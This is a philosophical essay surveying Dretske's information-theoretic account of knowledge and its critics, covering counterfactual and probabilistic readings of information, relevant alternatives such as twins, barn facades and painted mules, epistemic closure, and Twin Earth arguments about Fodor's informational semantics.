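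They concede that without a probability of 1 they lose Dretske's explanation of why a ticket-holder can't know before the draw that she will lose, though they think other explanations are available. They may be giving up less than they suppose. The ticket-holder's evidence is the rules of the lottery, which would be the same if her ticket were going to win, so the rules don't carry the information that she will lose. But if another ticket had won, the newspaper would have printed another number, and this is true even of a newspaper with one misprint in ten thousand. The counterfactual reading therefore separates the ticket-holder from the newspaper's readers, as most people's judgments do, without a special decision to ignore misprints.

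### The shell game

Scarantino attacked the theory in 2008 with an example that Dretske had used for a different purpose. Two players know that a peanut is under one of four shells. It is under shell 4. The first player turns over shells 1 and 2, finds nothing, and puts them back. The second player does not see this. Then both watch someone turn over shell 3, which is also empty.

The first player now knows that the peanut is under shell 4, while the second knows only that it is under 1, 2 or 4. Dretske's definition accounts for this difference because it includes what the receiver already knows. Given what the first player knew, the empty shell raises the probability that the peanut is under shell 4 from 1/2 to 1, so it carries that information to the first player. Given what the second player knew, the probability rises only from 1/4 to 1/3, so the empty shell does not carry that information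 to the second player.

Cohen and Meskin have only one conditional to evaluate, and it mentions neither player: if the peanut were not under shell 4, shell 3 would not have been empty. This looks false, because the peanut might have been under shell 1 or shell 2 instead. If so, the emptiness of shell 3 does not carry the information that the peanut is under shell 4 to anyone, including the player who has just found out where it is. We could try to make the conditional true by holding fixed that shells 1 and 2 are empty. But then the emptiness of shell 3 carries the information to both players, including the second, who still doesn't know where the peanut is. Scarantino adds that the theory does not specify what determines whether the conditional is true.

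Cohen and Meskin (2006) were prepared to say that both players receive the information. On their view, only the first comes to know where the peanut is, because her knowledge also depends on what she learned from shells 1 and 2. That makes the relation between information and knowledge less simple than Dretske hoped.

I think a better defense accepts that the conditional about shell 3 is false and considers all of the first player's evidence together, as she would in explaining what she knows. If the peanut were not under shell 4, then shells 1, 2 and 3 would not *all* have been empty. That is plainly true, so her three observations together carry the information, and the second player has made only one of them. But this defense gives up Dretske's way of talking about the last shell. When the first player reaches for shell 4, it is natural to explain her action by saying that she learned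 from shell 3 where the peanut was. The counterfactual theorist has to say that she learned from shell 3 only that the peanut wasn't there, and inferred its location from all three observations.

### Conjunction and the xerox principle

Hilmi Demir argued, also in 2008, that the advantages Cohen and Meskin claim for their theory are not real. In his view, a probabilistic theory can also leave out the receiver's knowledge, by fixing a probability distribution for the source. Cohen and Meskin answer that this helps only if the distribution does not depend on what anyone knows or believes. Demir also argued that their theory violates the principle that a signal carrying information about each of two things carries information about both together.

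Cohen and Meskin replied to both critics in the same year, and on this charge the standard semantics for counterfactuals supports them. Suppose that a state would not have occurred without *F*, and would not have occurred without *G*. Each of the most similar worlds where "*F* and *G*" is false is also among the most similar worlds where *F* is false or among the most similar worlds where *G* is false, so the state is absent from all of them. The state therefore would not have occurred unless both *F* and *G* had been so, which means that, on the counterfactual account, it carries the information that both hold.

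The other direction causes trouble, because a state can carry the information that *F* and *G* without carrying the information that *G*. The headache, for example, was a conclusive reason to believe in a headache and a full set of limbs, but not a conclusive reason to believe in a full set of limbs. This is an instance of a well-known feature of the similarity analysis. Schwarz discusses the inference from "if it had rained or snowed, the match would have been cancelled" to "if it had snowed, the match would have been cancelled". The inference sounds fine, but the analysis does not validate it, since the most similar worlds with rain or snow may all be rainy ones.

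One could change the semantics to make the inference valid, but the counterfactual reading would then lose the tolerance that made it attractive for a theory of information. "There is no fire" is logically equivalent to "there is no fire and someone burns toast, or there is no fire and nobody burns toast". If equivalent antecedents are interchangeable, the new rule would take us from "if there had been no fire, the alarm would have been silent" to "if there had been no fire and someone had burnt toast, the alarm would have been silent". The second conditional is false, so the first would have to be false too, even on a night when the kitchen is empty. It is less damaging to add McBride's requirement that the conditional hold for each conjunct separately.

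Chains of signals cause a more serious problem. Suppose that Mia is at work with her phone in her pocket. Her smoke alarm makes the phone buzz when it sounds. At noon there is a fire at her house, the alarm sounds and the phone buzzes. Her brother had planned to call her at noon for a chat, but he is busy putting out the fire. Three worlds matter:

| World | Fire | Alarm sounds | Phone buzzes |
|---|---|---|---|
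| The actual world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most similar world without a sounding: the alarm's battery is flat | Yes | No | No |
| Most similar world without a fire: Mia's brother calls | No | No | Yes |

If the alarm had not sounded, the phone would not have buzzed, because the fire would still have kept her brother busy. So the buzz carries the information that the alarm is sounding. If there had been no fire, the alarm would not have sounded, so the sounding carries the information that there is a fire. But if there had been no fire, the phone would have buzzed anyway, so the buzz does not carry the information that there is a fire. The xerox principle therefore fails.

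On the law reading the principle survives, because the last row of the table is a world in which the phone buzzes without the alarm sounding. As long as that world is in the set, the buzz does not carry the information that the alarm is sounding, so the first link of the chain fails. On the counterfactual reading, we can ignore the brother's call when we evaluate one link but must consider it when we evaluate the whole chain. *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* argues more generally that, under the standard logic of counterfactuals, the definition conflicts with fairly straightforward properties of information flow. Anyone who shares Dretske's view that information could not flow without transitivity will find this a strong reason to prefer a fixed set of worlds. Someone less attached to the principle can call Mia's case a good counterexample, since a buzz in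 her pocket would be a poor guide to whether her house was on fire.

### A backup that does nothing

David Lewis imagined a censor who stands by while somebody looks at a scene with normal eyes. The scene causes a matching visual experience, so the censor does nothing. If the scene had been different, he would have stepped in and produced the same experience.

For example, a thermometer is in a room at 70°F, and the room's warmth moves the pointer to 70 in the usual way. A standby device connected to the pointer would have moved it to 70 if the room had been at any other temperature. The room's temperature caused the pointer's position but was not necessary for it.

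On the counterfactual reading, the pointer does not carry the information that the room is at 70°F, because the pointer would have been at 70 even if the room had been at a different temperature. It does carry the information that either the room is at 70°F or the device moved the pointer. The same is true on the law reading as long as the device is part of the circumstances, because then no law prevents the pointer from being at 70 in a cold room.

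The probability reading depends on how often the device is there. Suppose that the room is at 70°F on 10% of days. If the device is always connected, the pointer is always at 70, and the probability that the room is at 70°F given the pointer's position is .1, exactly what it was before. If instead the device is there on one day in a thousand, regardless of the temperature, the probability is

$$\frac{.1}{.1 + (.9 \times .001)} \approx .991$$

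Under the 1981 definition, the pointer at 70 then fails to carry the information on any day, unless the receiver knows that the device is absent. Under the counterfactual reading, the pointer carries the information on the 999 days without the device, but not on the one day with it.

The case shows that causation and information differ, but it doesn't seem to refute the claim that information requires a necessary condition. It would be a good objection to someone who thought that a cause must be necessary for its effect in the circumstances. But the pointer seems to carry no information about the temperature while the device is connected, since someone who checked it every hour would read "70" through a heat wave and a frost. Dretske had already denied that a causal connection suffices for information, using the example of a volcano whose lava would have been there anyway, and Cohen and Meskin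 agree with him that the informational relation is not a causal one.

Lewis's original case is more open to disagreement. If the person's eyes are working and the censor never intervenes, she seems to see the scene. Dretske holds that the object a person sees is the object she is getting information about. If she sees the scene without getting information about it, that is a problem for his account of seeing, but it gives us no reason to think that her experience indicates what the scene is like. She would have had the same experience in front of any other scene.

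A backup does not always destroy information. Suppose a smoke alarm has two sensors, and a fire sets it off through one of them. If that sensor had failed, the other would have set off the alarm. The alarm still depends on the fire, because neither sensor would have reacted without one, but it does not show which sensor detected the smoke. A state can therefore carry information about a distant cause while carrying none about a link in the chain between them.

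### Necessary truths

A state cannot usefully carry the information that 2 + 2 = 4 on any of the three readings. The 1981 definition excludes this case by requiring *F* to have a probability below 1 beforehand, and Dretske likewise restricts his account of perceptual knowledge to contingent facts, which could have been otherwise.

A law definition needs an explicit requirement that *F* could have failed to hold, in order to exclude logical truths. In Scarantino's version, *s* must be *F* "by virtue of a law of nature or logic" given the signal. Read literally, this lets every state carry every logical truth, since a logical truth holds given anything. But laws were brought in to capture dependence, and a state cannot depend on something that never varies.

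Cohen and Meskin require the counterfactual to be non-vacuously true. There are no worlds where 2 + 2 is not 4, so "if 2 + 2 were not 4, the alarm would not have sounded" and "if 2 + 2 were not 4, the alarm would have sounded" are both vacuously true. Without the requirement, the alarm's sounding would carry information about every truth of arithmetic. They also mention the more adventurous option of adopting a semantics on which some conditionals with impossible antecedents are false. One would then have to say which impossible situations are most similar to the actual one.

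The restriction can look too severe, because a student who asks a calculator for the thousandth prime and reads "7919" seems to have learned something. The best reply is probably that the display carries information about contingent facts, such as which numeral the program produces for that request. It does not narrow down the possibilities for the thousandth prime, because there was only one. If the student also knows that the program works correctly, she can infer the mathematical truth from the numeral.

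## Which alternatives count: background conditions, lookalikes and identical twins

Almost any reading could occur without its feature. A fuel gauge can stick at "half" while the tank runs dry, a short circuit can ring a doorbell, and a person can hallucinate. If each of these possibilities has some probability, however small, no reading raises the probability of its feature to 1. On the 1981 definition, gauges, doorbells and eyes would then never carry information about anything, and nobody would know anything by perception, since Dretske defined perceptual knowledge as belief caused by information.

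Dretske expected this objection and accepted that our senses are fallible. He answered that most of the ways a reading could go wrong should not count when we work out what it carries information about.

### Channel conditions

In a measuring instrument with a pointer on a scale, the spring could weaken, the electrical resistance of the leads could change, or a prankster or a god could interfere. Engineers ignore these possibilities when they describe a good instrument as a noiseless channel. Dretske argues that they have to, because communication theory measures how some conditions vary with others and needs a fixed background to do so. If every logical possibility counted, every channel would be noisy. Similarly, he says, no refrigerator would ever be empty if dust and molecules counted as things.

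The facts in this fixed background are the channel conditions, and possible changes in them are irrelevant alternatives. When working out what a voltmeter carries information about, Dretske sets the probability that its spring will behave like silly putty at 0, though he doesn't deny that this could, in some sense, happen.

In his later work, Dretske takes the same view of failures that have a real chance of happening, such as a defective new battery or a hallucinogen in his morning coffee. Channel conditions must actually hold, but nobody has to know that they do. As long as the coffee was harmless, his experience of bananas in the grocery store can still carry the information that they are bananas. Or suppose that one fuel gauge in a thousand sticks at "half". On this view, the other 999 carry information about fuel, even if their owners have never checked them. The stuck gauge carries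 none, even when its tank happens to be half full.

This answers the objection about broken instruments, but not every false positive comes from a fault. Dretske used a doorbell as an example, and counted the intact wires and the absence of a button-pressing demon as channel conditions. Scarantino is willing to grant this but points out that naughty children sometimes press the button and run away. If they are responsible for one ring in 200, the probability that a visitor is at the door, given a ring, is .995.

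Dretske could reply that the ring still carries the information that someone pressed the button, since the children do press it, but not that there is a visitor. This is consistent, but people go to the door because they expect a visitor. Scarantino thinks that most signals of practical interest have some common source of error like the children, and he concludes that the theory should stop requiring a probability of 1.

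Likelihood alone can't explain why the children count and the silly putty doesn't. In one of Dretske's examples, Jimmy comes home, and he has a twin brother, Johnny, who rarely gets home so early. Dretske says that as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility, you can't see that it is Jimmy, even if it is extremely unlikely to be Johnny. Yet Dretske ignores the possibility that a new battery is defective, which might well be more likely than Johnny getting home early.

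A more promising idea is that Johnny and the children are possibilities at the source, because they concern who is at the door, while wires and batteries belong to the path between the source and the receiver. But the boundary between source and path depends on the question. Someone who presses the test button on a smoke alarm, for example, wants to find out about the battery. The 1981 book also describes channel conditions as conditions that generate no information for the signal to carry. This doesn't help much in deciding which alternatives are relevant, because a condition generates no information only if it has no relevant alternatives.

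### What the receiver knows

What the receiver already knows, which is *k* in Dretske's definition, also rules out alternatives. In Dretske's chess example, the player knows that her opponent's pieces occupy every square the knight could have moved to except KB-3 and KB-5. If those two are equally likely, learning that the knight is not on KB-3 raises the probability of KB-5 from 1/2 to 1. For a spectator who thinks eight squares are equally likely, it raises the probability only from 1/8 to 1/7.

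What you already know can also stop a signal from giving you information it would otherwise give. In *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, Jäger (2004) gives the example of Jenny, whose distinctive knock can't inform you that she has arrived if you have just watched her walk up to the door.

Both *k* and the channel conditions make the probability of 1 easier to reach, but the receiver has to know a fact for it to be part of *k*, whereas a channel condition only has to hold. If the occupied squares were a channel condition, anyone could learn the knight's position from the news about KB-3, even without having seen the board, which seems wrong. It seems equally wrong to make facts about the springs in a fuel gauge part of *k*, because drivers would then have to know them to learn their fuel level from the gauge.

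In a 1988 passage that Scarantino quotes, Dretske argues that *k* makes information relative but not subjective. He compares information with weight. People weigh less on the moon than on earth, but their weight in either place is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, once we have specified what someone knows, what a signal carries for her is an objective question. Scarantino agrees, and adds that the background may be hypothetical, so we can ask what a signal *would* carry for a receiver with given data. He still calls such information mind-dependent, because it exists only relative to possible receivers.

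### Judy and Trudy

Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) describes Sam, who sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy. Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. Sam can know that this is Judy if he regularly tells the twins apart, even without knowing how he does it. But if he often mistakes one for the other, he is right only by accident.

Suppose that Sam can't tell them apart, and call the way Judy looks to him "the look". Trudy would produce the same look. If each twin is equally likely to turn up on any day that she is in town, and nobody else looks like them, then

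$$P(\text{Judy} \mid \text{look}) = \frac{\text{Judy's days in town}}{\text{Judy's days in town} + \text{Trudy's days in town}}$$

| Where Trudy lives | Probability that it is Judy, given the look |
|---|---|
| In the same town as Judy | 1/2 |
| Abroad, with a two-week visit each year | 365/379, or about .963 |
| Abroad, with a one-day visit every ten years | about .9997 |
| Abroad, and she never visits | 1 |

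If the twins live in the same town, the look does not carry the information that it is Judy. It carries the information that it is Judy or Trudy. If Trudy never visits, the look does carry the information that it is Judy. But Judy, the light, Sam's eyes and the state of his brain can be exactly the same in both cases. So we can't find out what a state carries information about just by examining the state and its cause. (Philosophers also use twin cases in which the same inner state has a different outer cause in a different environment. Here it is enough that Trudy could have been in the street.)

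The middle rows are harder. If we average over all days, the look never carries the information that it is Judy, even in the forty-ninth week of Trudy's absence. It seems natural instead to hold Trudy's absence fixed while she is abroad. The probability is then 1, and Sam gets the information on most days of the year.

But then we need a limit on which facts we may hold fixed. Suppose Trudy is in town but at the dentist. If we hold that fixed as well, the probability is again 1. We could do the same if she is just around the corner. Whenever the woman in front of Sam is Judy, there is some fact about Trudy's whereabouts that would make the probability 1 if we held it fixed. If we may hold any fact fixed, then the look carries the information that it is Judy every time it is Judy, and the condition that the state exclude false positives rules nothing out. The memo with Herman's name would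 also carry the information that Herman had lost the draw, since we could hold fixed that the lot did not fall on Barbara. Dretske introduced the example to avoid that result.

Sam's knowledge could settle some of these cases. If he has just said goodbye to Trudy at the airport, her absence is part of *k*, and the look carries the information that it is Judy. If he has never heard of Trudy, *k* doesn't rule her out, and his ignorance of her doesn't give him that information.

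Goldman's test is whether Sam would still have taken the woman in front of him for Judy if she had been Trudy. If he would have, and Trudy is a relevant alternative, Sam doesn't know that it is Judy. The counterfactual account of information depends instead on what would have happened if Judy had not been there. If Trudy was at the dentist, the most similar situation without Judy may well be one in which the street is empty and Sam has no such experience. The account then implies that the look carries the information. Goldman's conditional mentions Trudy explicitly, and the twins look the same to Sam, so it is true wherever she lives or happens to be. Whether the test denies Sam knowledge therefore depends entirely on whether Trudy is a relevant alternative.

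### A photograph of Judy

In 1977, Dennis Stampe used identical twins to make a different point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a photograph can be of Judy and not of her twin Trudy even though it resembles both equally, and it can be of Judy without looking much like her. The photograph seems to be of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it.

The necessary-condition account allows a state to be *of* Judy without carrying the information *that* she is Judy. The photograph of Judy is therefore consistent with the account, even though Judy was not necessary for the image, which Trudy would also have produced. Dretske takes the analogous view of seeing. A person who looks at a distant duck in dim light may see the duck, and get information about it, without getting the information that it is a duck.

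So the photograph can carry information about Judy without carrying the information that she is Judy. Suppose the police want to know whether the woman outside a bank was wearing a hat. They can tell from the photograph, because the image would have been different if she had been bareheaded. But they can't tell from it which twin she was. Similarly, Sam may know a lot about the woman he sees, such as that she is waving at him, without knowing who she is.

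In ordinary cases, the account can explain why the photograph is of Judy in the first place. The image would have changed if Judy had taken off her hat, but not if Trudy, on the other side of town, had taken off hers. Similarly, a thermometer carries information about the room it is in, not about a neighbor's room at the same temperature.

This explanation fails if there is a backup like Lewis's censor. If an editor would have replaced any different image with an exact copy of this one, the image doesn't depend on Judy's hat or anything else about her, but it is surely still a photograph of Judy. A complete theory of what states are about would therefore need something besides necessary conditions, and a causal link is the obvious candidate. This limits what the necessary-condition account can explain, but doesn't show that it is wrong about information.

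### Barns that are only fronts

In the same article, Goldman describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. Henry has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and most people would say he knows it is a barn. Goldman then supposes that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has only just arrived and has seen none of them, and this barn is real. Goldman expects people to withdraw the claim that Henry knows it is a barn.

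The barn caused Henry's belief in both versions of the story, and his evidence is the same in both. This was one of Goldman's reasons for abandoning his own causal theory of knowledge. He proposed instead that a person knows that p only if he can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant alternative in which p is false. The possibility that Henry is looking at a fake exists in both versions, because somebody could have put one up on that spot anyway. The facades make this possibility relevant or, as Goldman adds, make us *consider* it relevant.

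If we count the facades as relevant alternatives, Henry's experience carries the information that there is a barn or a facade in front of him, but not that there is a barn. The counterfactual account may imply otherwise. Suppose the farmer would have kept the site as a meadow if he had not built the barn. Then in the most similar situation without a barn, Henry sees grass, so on this account his experience carries the information that there is a barn. Anyone who thinks Henry lacks knowledge because he lacks this information has a reason to reject the counterfactual account.

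### Zebras and painted mules

Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, returns to an example he first used in 1970. A visitor to a zoo sees a zebra in good light and recognizes it as a zebra. A cleverly painted mule would have looked the same to her. Stine (1976) defends the natural verdict that the visitor can know the animal is a zebra without looking for a paint can or trying paint remover on it, because a disguised mule is not a relevant hypothesis in a normal, honest zoo.

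The visitor also knows that if the animal is a zebra, it is not a painted mule. According to the principle of *closure*, anyone who knows that *P*, and knows that *P* implies *Q*, knows that *Q*, so she must also know that the animal is not a painted mule. Dretske rejects this principle. He points out that regret doesn't work this way. Tom regrets drinking three martinis, but he doesn't regret drinking something, although he knows that the first implies the second.

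Dretske's main argument is that closure leads to skepticism. Whatever we perceive, we can describe an incompatible situation, which he calls a perceptual twin, that would affect our senses in the same way. We can't see that we are not in the twin situation, so if perceptual knowledge required knowing this, we would have none. He therefore divides the implications of what we see into lightweight and heavyweight ones. If you can see that there are cookies in a jar, you can also see the lightweight implication that the jar is not empty, but not the heavyweight implication that you are not hallucinating the cookies.

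Many philosophers find this hard to accept. It sounds ridiculous to say that you know you have hands but don't know that you are not a handless brain in a vat. Dretske agrees, but he denies that sounding ridiculous makes it false. It also sounds ridiculous to call a refrigerator empty and add that it has lots of things in it, but the remark is true if the things are gas molecules.

Jäger argues that Dretske can't reject closure while keeping his theory of information. Let *Z* be that the animal is a zebra, *M* that it is a painted mule, and *r* the way it looks to the visitor. If *r* carries the information that *Z*, then

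$$P(Z \mid r, k) = 1$$

Since *Z* entails not-*M*, it follows that

$$P(\neg M \mid r, k) = 1$$

For *r* to carry the information that not-*M*, the probability of not-*M* must also be below 1 given *k* alone. Jäger thinks Dretske has to accept this, because Dretske takes skeptical possibilities seriously and so presumably gives them some chance of being true. It follows that the look of the animal carries the information that it is not a painted mule. By the same argument, the sight of a hand carries the information that there is a material world. Jäger considers both results absurd. He adds that if the visitor infers that the animal is not a painted mule, her belief comes from a signal that carries that information, and so seems to meet Dretske's conditions for knowledge. Jäger reports that Dretske accepted these criticisms but was fairly optimistic that he could repair the theory.

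However, there is a problem with the argument when the two animals look exactly alike. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(M \mid r, k) = \frac{P(r \mid M, k)\,P(M \mid k)}{P(r \mid k)}$$

Jäger needs the prior probability of a painted mule to be 0 in one step of his argument and above 0 in another. If a painted mule would certainly produce the same look, then $P(r \mid M, k) = 1$, so the probability of a mule given the look can be 0 only if it was 0 beforehand. Suppose one in 10,000 of the striped animals in zoos is a painted mule. Then the look doesn't carry the information that the animal is a zebra, and Jäger's argument can't begin. If the prior probability is 0 instead, the look can carry that information, but it doesn't carry the information that the animal is not a painted mule, because that was already certain.

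On the 1981 definition, information is not closed under entailment, which is what Dretske wanted. In his 2006 reply to Jäger, he denied that a fact carries the information that whatever it entails is so. The drawback is that the animal's look carries the information that it is a zebra and not a painted mule, since this is logically equivalent to its being a zebra, but does not carry the information that it is not a painted mule. John Hawthorne, who opposed Dretske in their debate, argues that rejecting closure for knowledge would similarly allow someone to know a conjunction without being in a position to know one of its parts.

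The answer also depends on *why* the probability of a painted mule is 0. If the visitor already knows that the zoo doesn't paint its mules, this is part of *k*. Her case is then no threat to closure, because she knows both that the animal is a zebra and that it is not a painted mule. Dretske needs a visitor who doesn't know this but can ignore the possibility anyway, as a driver can ignore a broken spring. But a painted mule would be in the pen, at the source, not on the path between the pen and her eyes. The distinction between source and path therefore doesn't entitle her to ignore it, and Dretske needs some other standard of relevance.

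### Standards of relevance

Goldman describes two views about where such a standard might come from. One is that a complete description of Henry's situation determines which alternatives are relevant. The other is that the choice depends partly on whoever is describing Henry. For example, someone who has just come from a class on Descartes's evil demon may take seriously possibilities that she would otherwise ignore. Goldman was attracted to the second view but left the question open. The answer matters for information because Dretske wanted information to exist before there were any minds. He called it the raw material from which minds were made.

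**Local frequency.** Perhaps an alternative is relevant if it occurs often enough in the neighborhood. This fits Henry's facades and explains why Trudy matters more if she lives in town, but it doesn't specify how large the neighborhood is. Goldman asks whether facsimiles would matter to Henry if they were all in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. Suppose Henry's district has 20 barns and 80 facades, and there are no other facades in the country. The frequency of real barns among things that look like barns is .2 in the district, about .96 in the county if it has 2,000 barns in all, about .9996 in the country if it has 200,000, and 1 on the spot where Henry is looking.

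Each of these frequencies is an objective fact, but it isn't obvious which one matters. The frequency in the area where an animal actually moves around may be a reasonable choice for the information its senses carry, though an animal can wander. "Often enough" also requires a threshold, and Dretske had rejected thresholds because he thought any place to put them would be arbitrary. This threshold would only decide which alternatives count, and the state would still have to exclude all of those. But we would have to decide whether the favor that the employees do Barbara once in a thousand draws happens often enough to count.

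Local frequency also makes information depend on things far from the state and its cause. If someone builds 80 facades over the next hill, Henry's experience may stop carrying the information that there is a barn, though nothing about him or the barn has changed. A scientist would therefore have to study Henry's surroundings as well as his brain to find out what information his experience carries, though this doesn't make the information subjective.

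**Physical possibility.** We could instead count every alternative that the laws of physics permit. This standard doesn't depend on where we draw a boundary or on what anyone cares about, so it keeps information objective. But it leaves very little information, because those laws permit Trudy to fly home early, zoo-keepers to paint their animals, and springs to break.

Rogers (2007), in *Is Dretske's Theory of Information Naturalistically Grounded?*, argues that the problem is more basic, because one state of a system that interacts with its environment never gives another state a probability of exactly 1. The laws that describe everyday instruments are approximations. Ohm's law, for example, treats the voltage across a material as proportional to the current through it, but no real material obeys it exactly. Physicists need the errors only to be tolerably small, whereas a probability of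 1 allows no error. The laws of classical physics for individual particles are exact, but Rogers points out that any system that interacts with its environment picks up some uncertainty from it.

Only a completely isolated system would avoid this problem. Rogers argues that such a system carries no information either, because its state at one time fixes its states at all other times, leaving no alternatives to rule out. That does not seem to follow, because Dretske's definition compares the probability of a feature with and without the signal, and without the signal many states of an isolated system may be possible. But thermometers and eyes are not isolated from their surroundings, so the skeptical objection still succeeds if we count everything that is physically possible.

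**The receiver's interests.** A third suggestion is that relevance depends on what the receiver needs to find out, and how badly. Dretske mentions the view that more possibilities of error matter when lives depend on the answer than when someone only wants a better score on an unimportant exam. Sam can perhaps ignore a twin who visits every ten years if he only wants to wave to a friend, but perhaps not if he is a bank clerk and the woman wants to withdraw Judy's savings.

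This may be a good description of how people use the word "know", but it is harder to accept as an account of what a state carries information about, because the same look would carry the information that it is Judy in the street but not in the bank. If mentioning a possibility also made it relevant, a smoke alarm could stop carrying the information that there is a fire because someone in the hallway mentioned that toast can set it off. Dretske makes a similar complaint about the corresponding theories of knowledge, which he thinks imply that philosophers who worry about skepticism are the most ignorant people in the world.

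His comparison with weight can preserve part of the claim that information is objective. Once we specify whose interests count and which alternatives they make relevant, whether the state excludes those alternatives is an objective question. But while the moon's gravity existed before anyone wanted to weigh anything, there were no interests before there were receivers, so on this standard nothing would have determined which alternatives a state had to exclude. That conflicts with Dretske's idea that minds developed out of information that already existed.

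Dretske came to think that communication theory could not settle such questions. He described the theory as a tool for expressing choices that people make on other grounds. If that is right, when we say that Sam's experience carries the information that this is Judy, we also have to say who else it might have been and what we are holding fixed.

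## Twin environments: the same inner state with a different outer cause

Judy and Trudy can both walk down Sam's street, so he might one day mistake one for the other. In a more famous kind of twin case, the lookalikes are so far apart that nobody ever has the chance to confuse them.

Hilary Putnam described the best-known example, Twin Earth, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H₂O. It has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviates to "XYZ". Everyone on Earth has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate there. (Human brains are largely water, so the match can't be perfect. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, follows the usual practice of ignoring this, and adds that an example like gold would make the same point.)

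Suppose an English speaker says "Cold water is good to drink on a hot day" and her duplicate makes the same sounds. Most philosophers think the two express different beliefs, one about H₂O and one about XYZ, although nothing inside them differs. Aydede (1997) says in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* that philosophers are so sure of this that they treat any theory that gives the two thoughts the same truth conditions as self-refuting.

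This verdict is about what thoughts represent, not about natural information, but it matters to anyone who hopes to explain representation by the information that inner states carry. If the same state occurs with H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other, the necessary-condition account seems to imply that it carries the same information on both.

### Two communities in a wood

Aydede moves the example to a single planet, in the days before modern chemistry. One community lives in a part of a wood where the streams contain only H₂O, and another lives in a part where they contain only XYZ. Nobody could tell the liquids apart without a modern laboratory, and nobody can travel between the two parts. Smith lives in the first community, and his duplicate, twin-Smith, lives in the second. When either man comes to a stream, he goes into the same brain state, *r*, and has a thought he would express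 with the word "water".

Neither H₂O nor XYZ is a necessary condition of *r*, because Twin-Smith goes into *r* with no H₂O in his part of the wood, and Smith goes into *r* with no XYZ nearby. Leaving aside mirages and glasses of vodka, *r* occurs only when one of the two liquids is present. The narrowest description of the liquid that gives a necessary condition of *r* is therefore "H₂O or XYZ".

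We can put the same point in terms of probabilities. Suppose that the two men go into *r* equally often.

| Occurrences of *r* that count | Probability of H₂O, given *r* | Probability of XYZ, given *r* | Probability of H₂O or XYZ, given *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both men's | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Smith's only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twin-Smith's only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the same in every row, so Smith's state carries the information that the liquid is H₂O or XYZ whichever occurrences we count, as long as the stream might have been dry. The dispute is about whether it also carries the more specific information that the liquid is H₂O. It does if we have a good reason to ignore the streams in the other part of the wood.

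One possible reason is that a liquid like XYZ is physically impossible, and another is that Smith could never come across it. Someone who accepts neither can conclude that the state carries only the disjunctive information, and that the thought is about H₂O or XYZ.

### Fodor's attempts to exclude XYZ

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in a language-like system of mental symbols, and that what a symbol means depends on what would cause someone to use it, given the laws of nature. Aydede calls this *pure informational semantics* and contrasts it with historical theories, on which a term refers to whatever its users have actually dealt with.

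On a historical theory, Smith's word "water" means H₂O because his community has only ever dealt with H₂O. Fodor can't give this answer, since he denies that a symbol's history matters to its meaning. He thinks that even Swampman, a duplicate of a person that springs into existence without any past, would have thoughts. On his theory, meaning depends on a person's dispositions to use the symbol, and Smith and twin-Smith have the same dispositions because they are duplicates.

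In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor dismisses the original Twin Earth story because, he argues, the laws of nature don't allow XYZ. If he is right, H₂O is a necessary condition of *r* after all. But this argument doesn't apply to lookalikes that do exist. People called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" long before chemists distinguished the two minerals. Fodor mentions jade himself and admits that such cases happen, but he regards them as accidents and is willing to give up any psychological generalization that would cover both twins. Aydede points out that Fodor must still explain why the twins' thoughts have different contents.

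Fodor's other suggestion, from 1990, is that an alternative matters only if it "really could, not just nomologically possibly could" cause the symbol. Someone must be able to come across it in practice, and it isn't enough that the laws of nature permit this. If the nearest XYZ is too far away to reach in a lifetime, "water" doesn't have a disjunctive meaning when you use it. If there is some nearby and you have missed it only by accident, the word does have a disjunctive meaning. On this view, Smith's thoughts are about H₂O and twin-Smith's are about XYZ.

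Aydede objects that this conflicts with what Fodor says about concepts of things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Fodor says the symbol for unicorns means *unicorn* because unicorns would cause people to use it in possible worlds where they exist. But Smith is at least as likely to meet XYZ as he is to meet a unicorn. If only things he could really meet count, unicorns can't give his unicorn symbol its meaning. If more remote possibilities also count, so does XYZ, and his symbol for water is disjunctive.

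Fodor could avoid the conflict by treating UNICORN as a complex concept made of simpler ones such as HORSE and HORN, and he was considering such an account at the time. This seems plausible for unicorns, but he would have to say the same about every concept of something that its owner can't encounter. Aydede thinks this goes against the theory's underlying idea that counterfactuals fix content.

It is also hard to say what someone "really could" come across. A taboo might stop everyone in Smith's community from using a passable route through the mountains. They might lack the means to cross the wood now but have it in twenty generations, or an alien spaceship might suddenly transport them to the other side. Aydede expects any standard weaker than physical impossibility to depend on history, culture and technology, and to look arbitrary. Goldman faced much the same problem with barn facsimiles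 in Sweden.

Fodor told Aydede that he didn't need to provide a criterion. Fodor said the laws that connect water with thoughts about it are local, and some counterfactuals bear on them while others don't. Aydede isn't sure what to make of this reply, but he thinks it reveals an uncertainty already present in Dretske's theory. The definition of information doesn't settle whether to treat the absence of XYZ from Smith's surroundings as a channel condition and hold it fixed, or to treat XYZ as one of the possibilities at the source, which the state would have to exclude.

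Fodor also appeals to people's intention to apply "water" to only one kind of stuff. If Smith's community could tell the two liquids apart, they would therefore apply the word only to H₂O. Fodor concludes that their use of the word for XYZ depends on their use of it for H₂O, and not the other way round. He uses this "asymmetric dependence" to explain error in general. Aydede replies that a theory of what makes thoughts meaningful can't rely on intentions, because they are already meaningful. Moreover, anyone who could tell the liquids apart would have learned some chemistry and would no longer have Smith's present dispositions. As things stand, Smith would apply his symbol to either liquid, and neither disposition seems to depend on the other.

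### The case for disjunctive content

Aydede concludes that Fodor's theory gives both men's thoughts the content "H₂O or XYZ", and he suggests that Fodor should perhaps welcome this. The liquids are outside the head, but the thinker's internal dispositions alone determine which liquids the content includes. Duplicates therefore share this content wherever they live.

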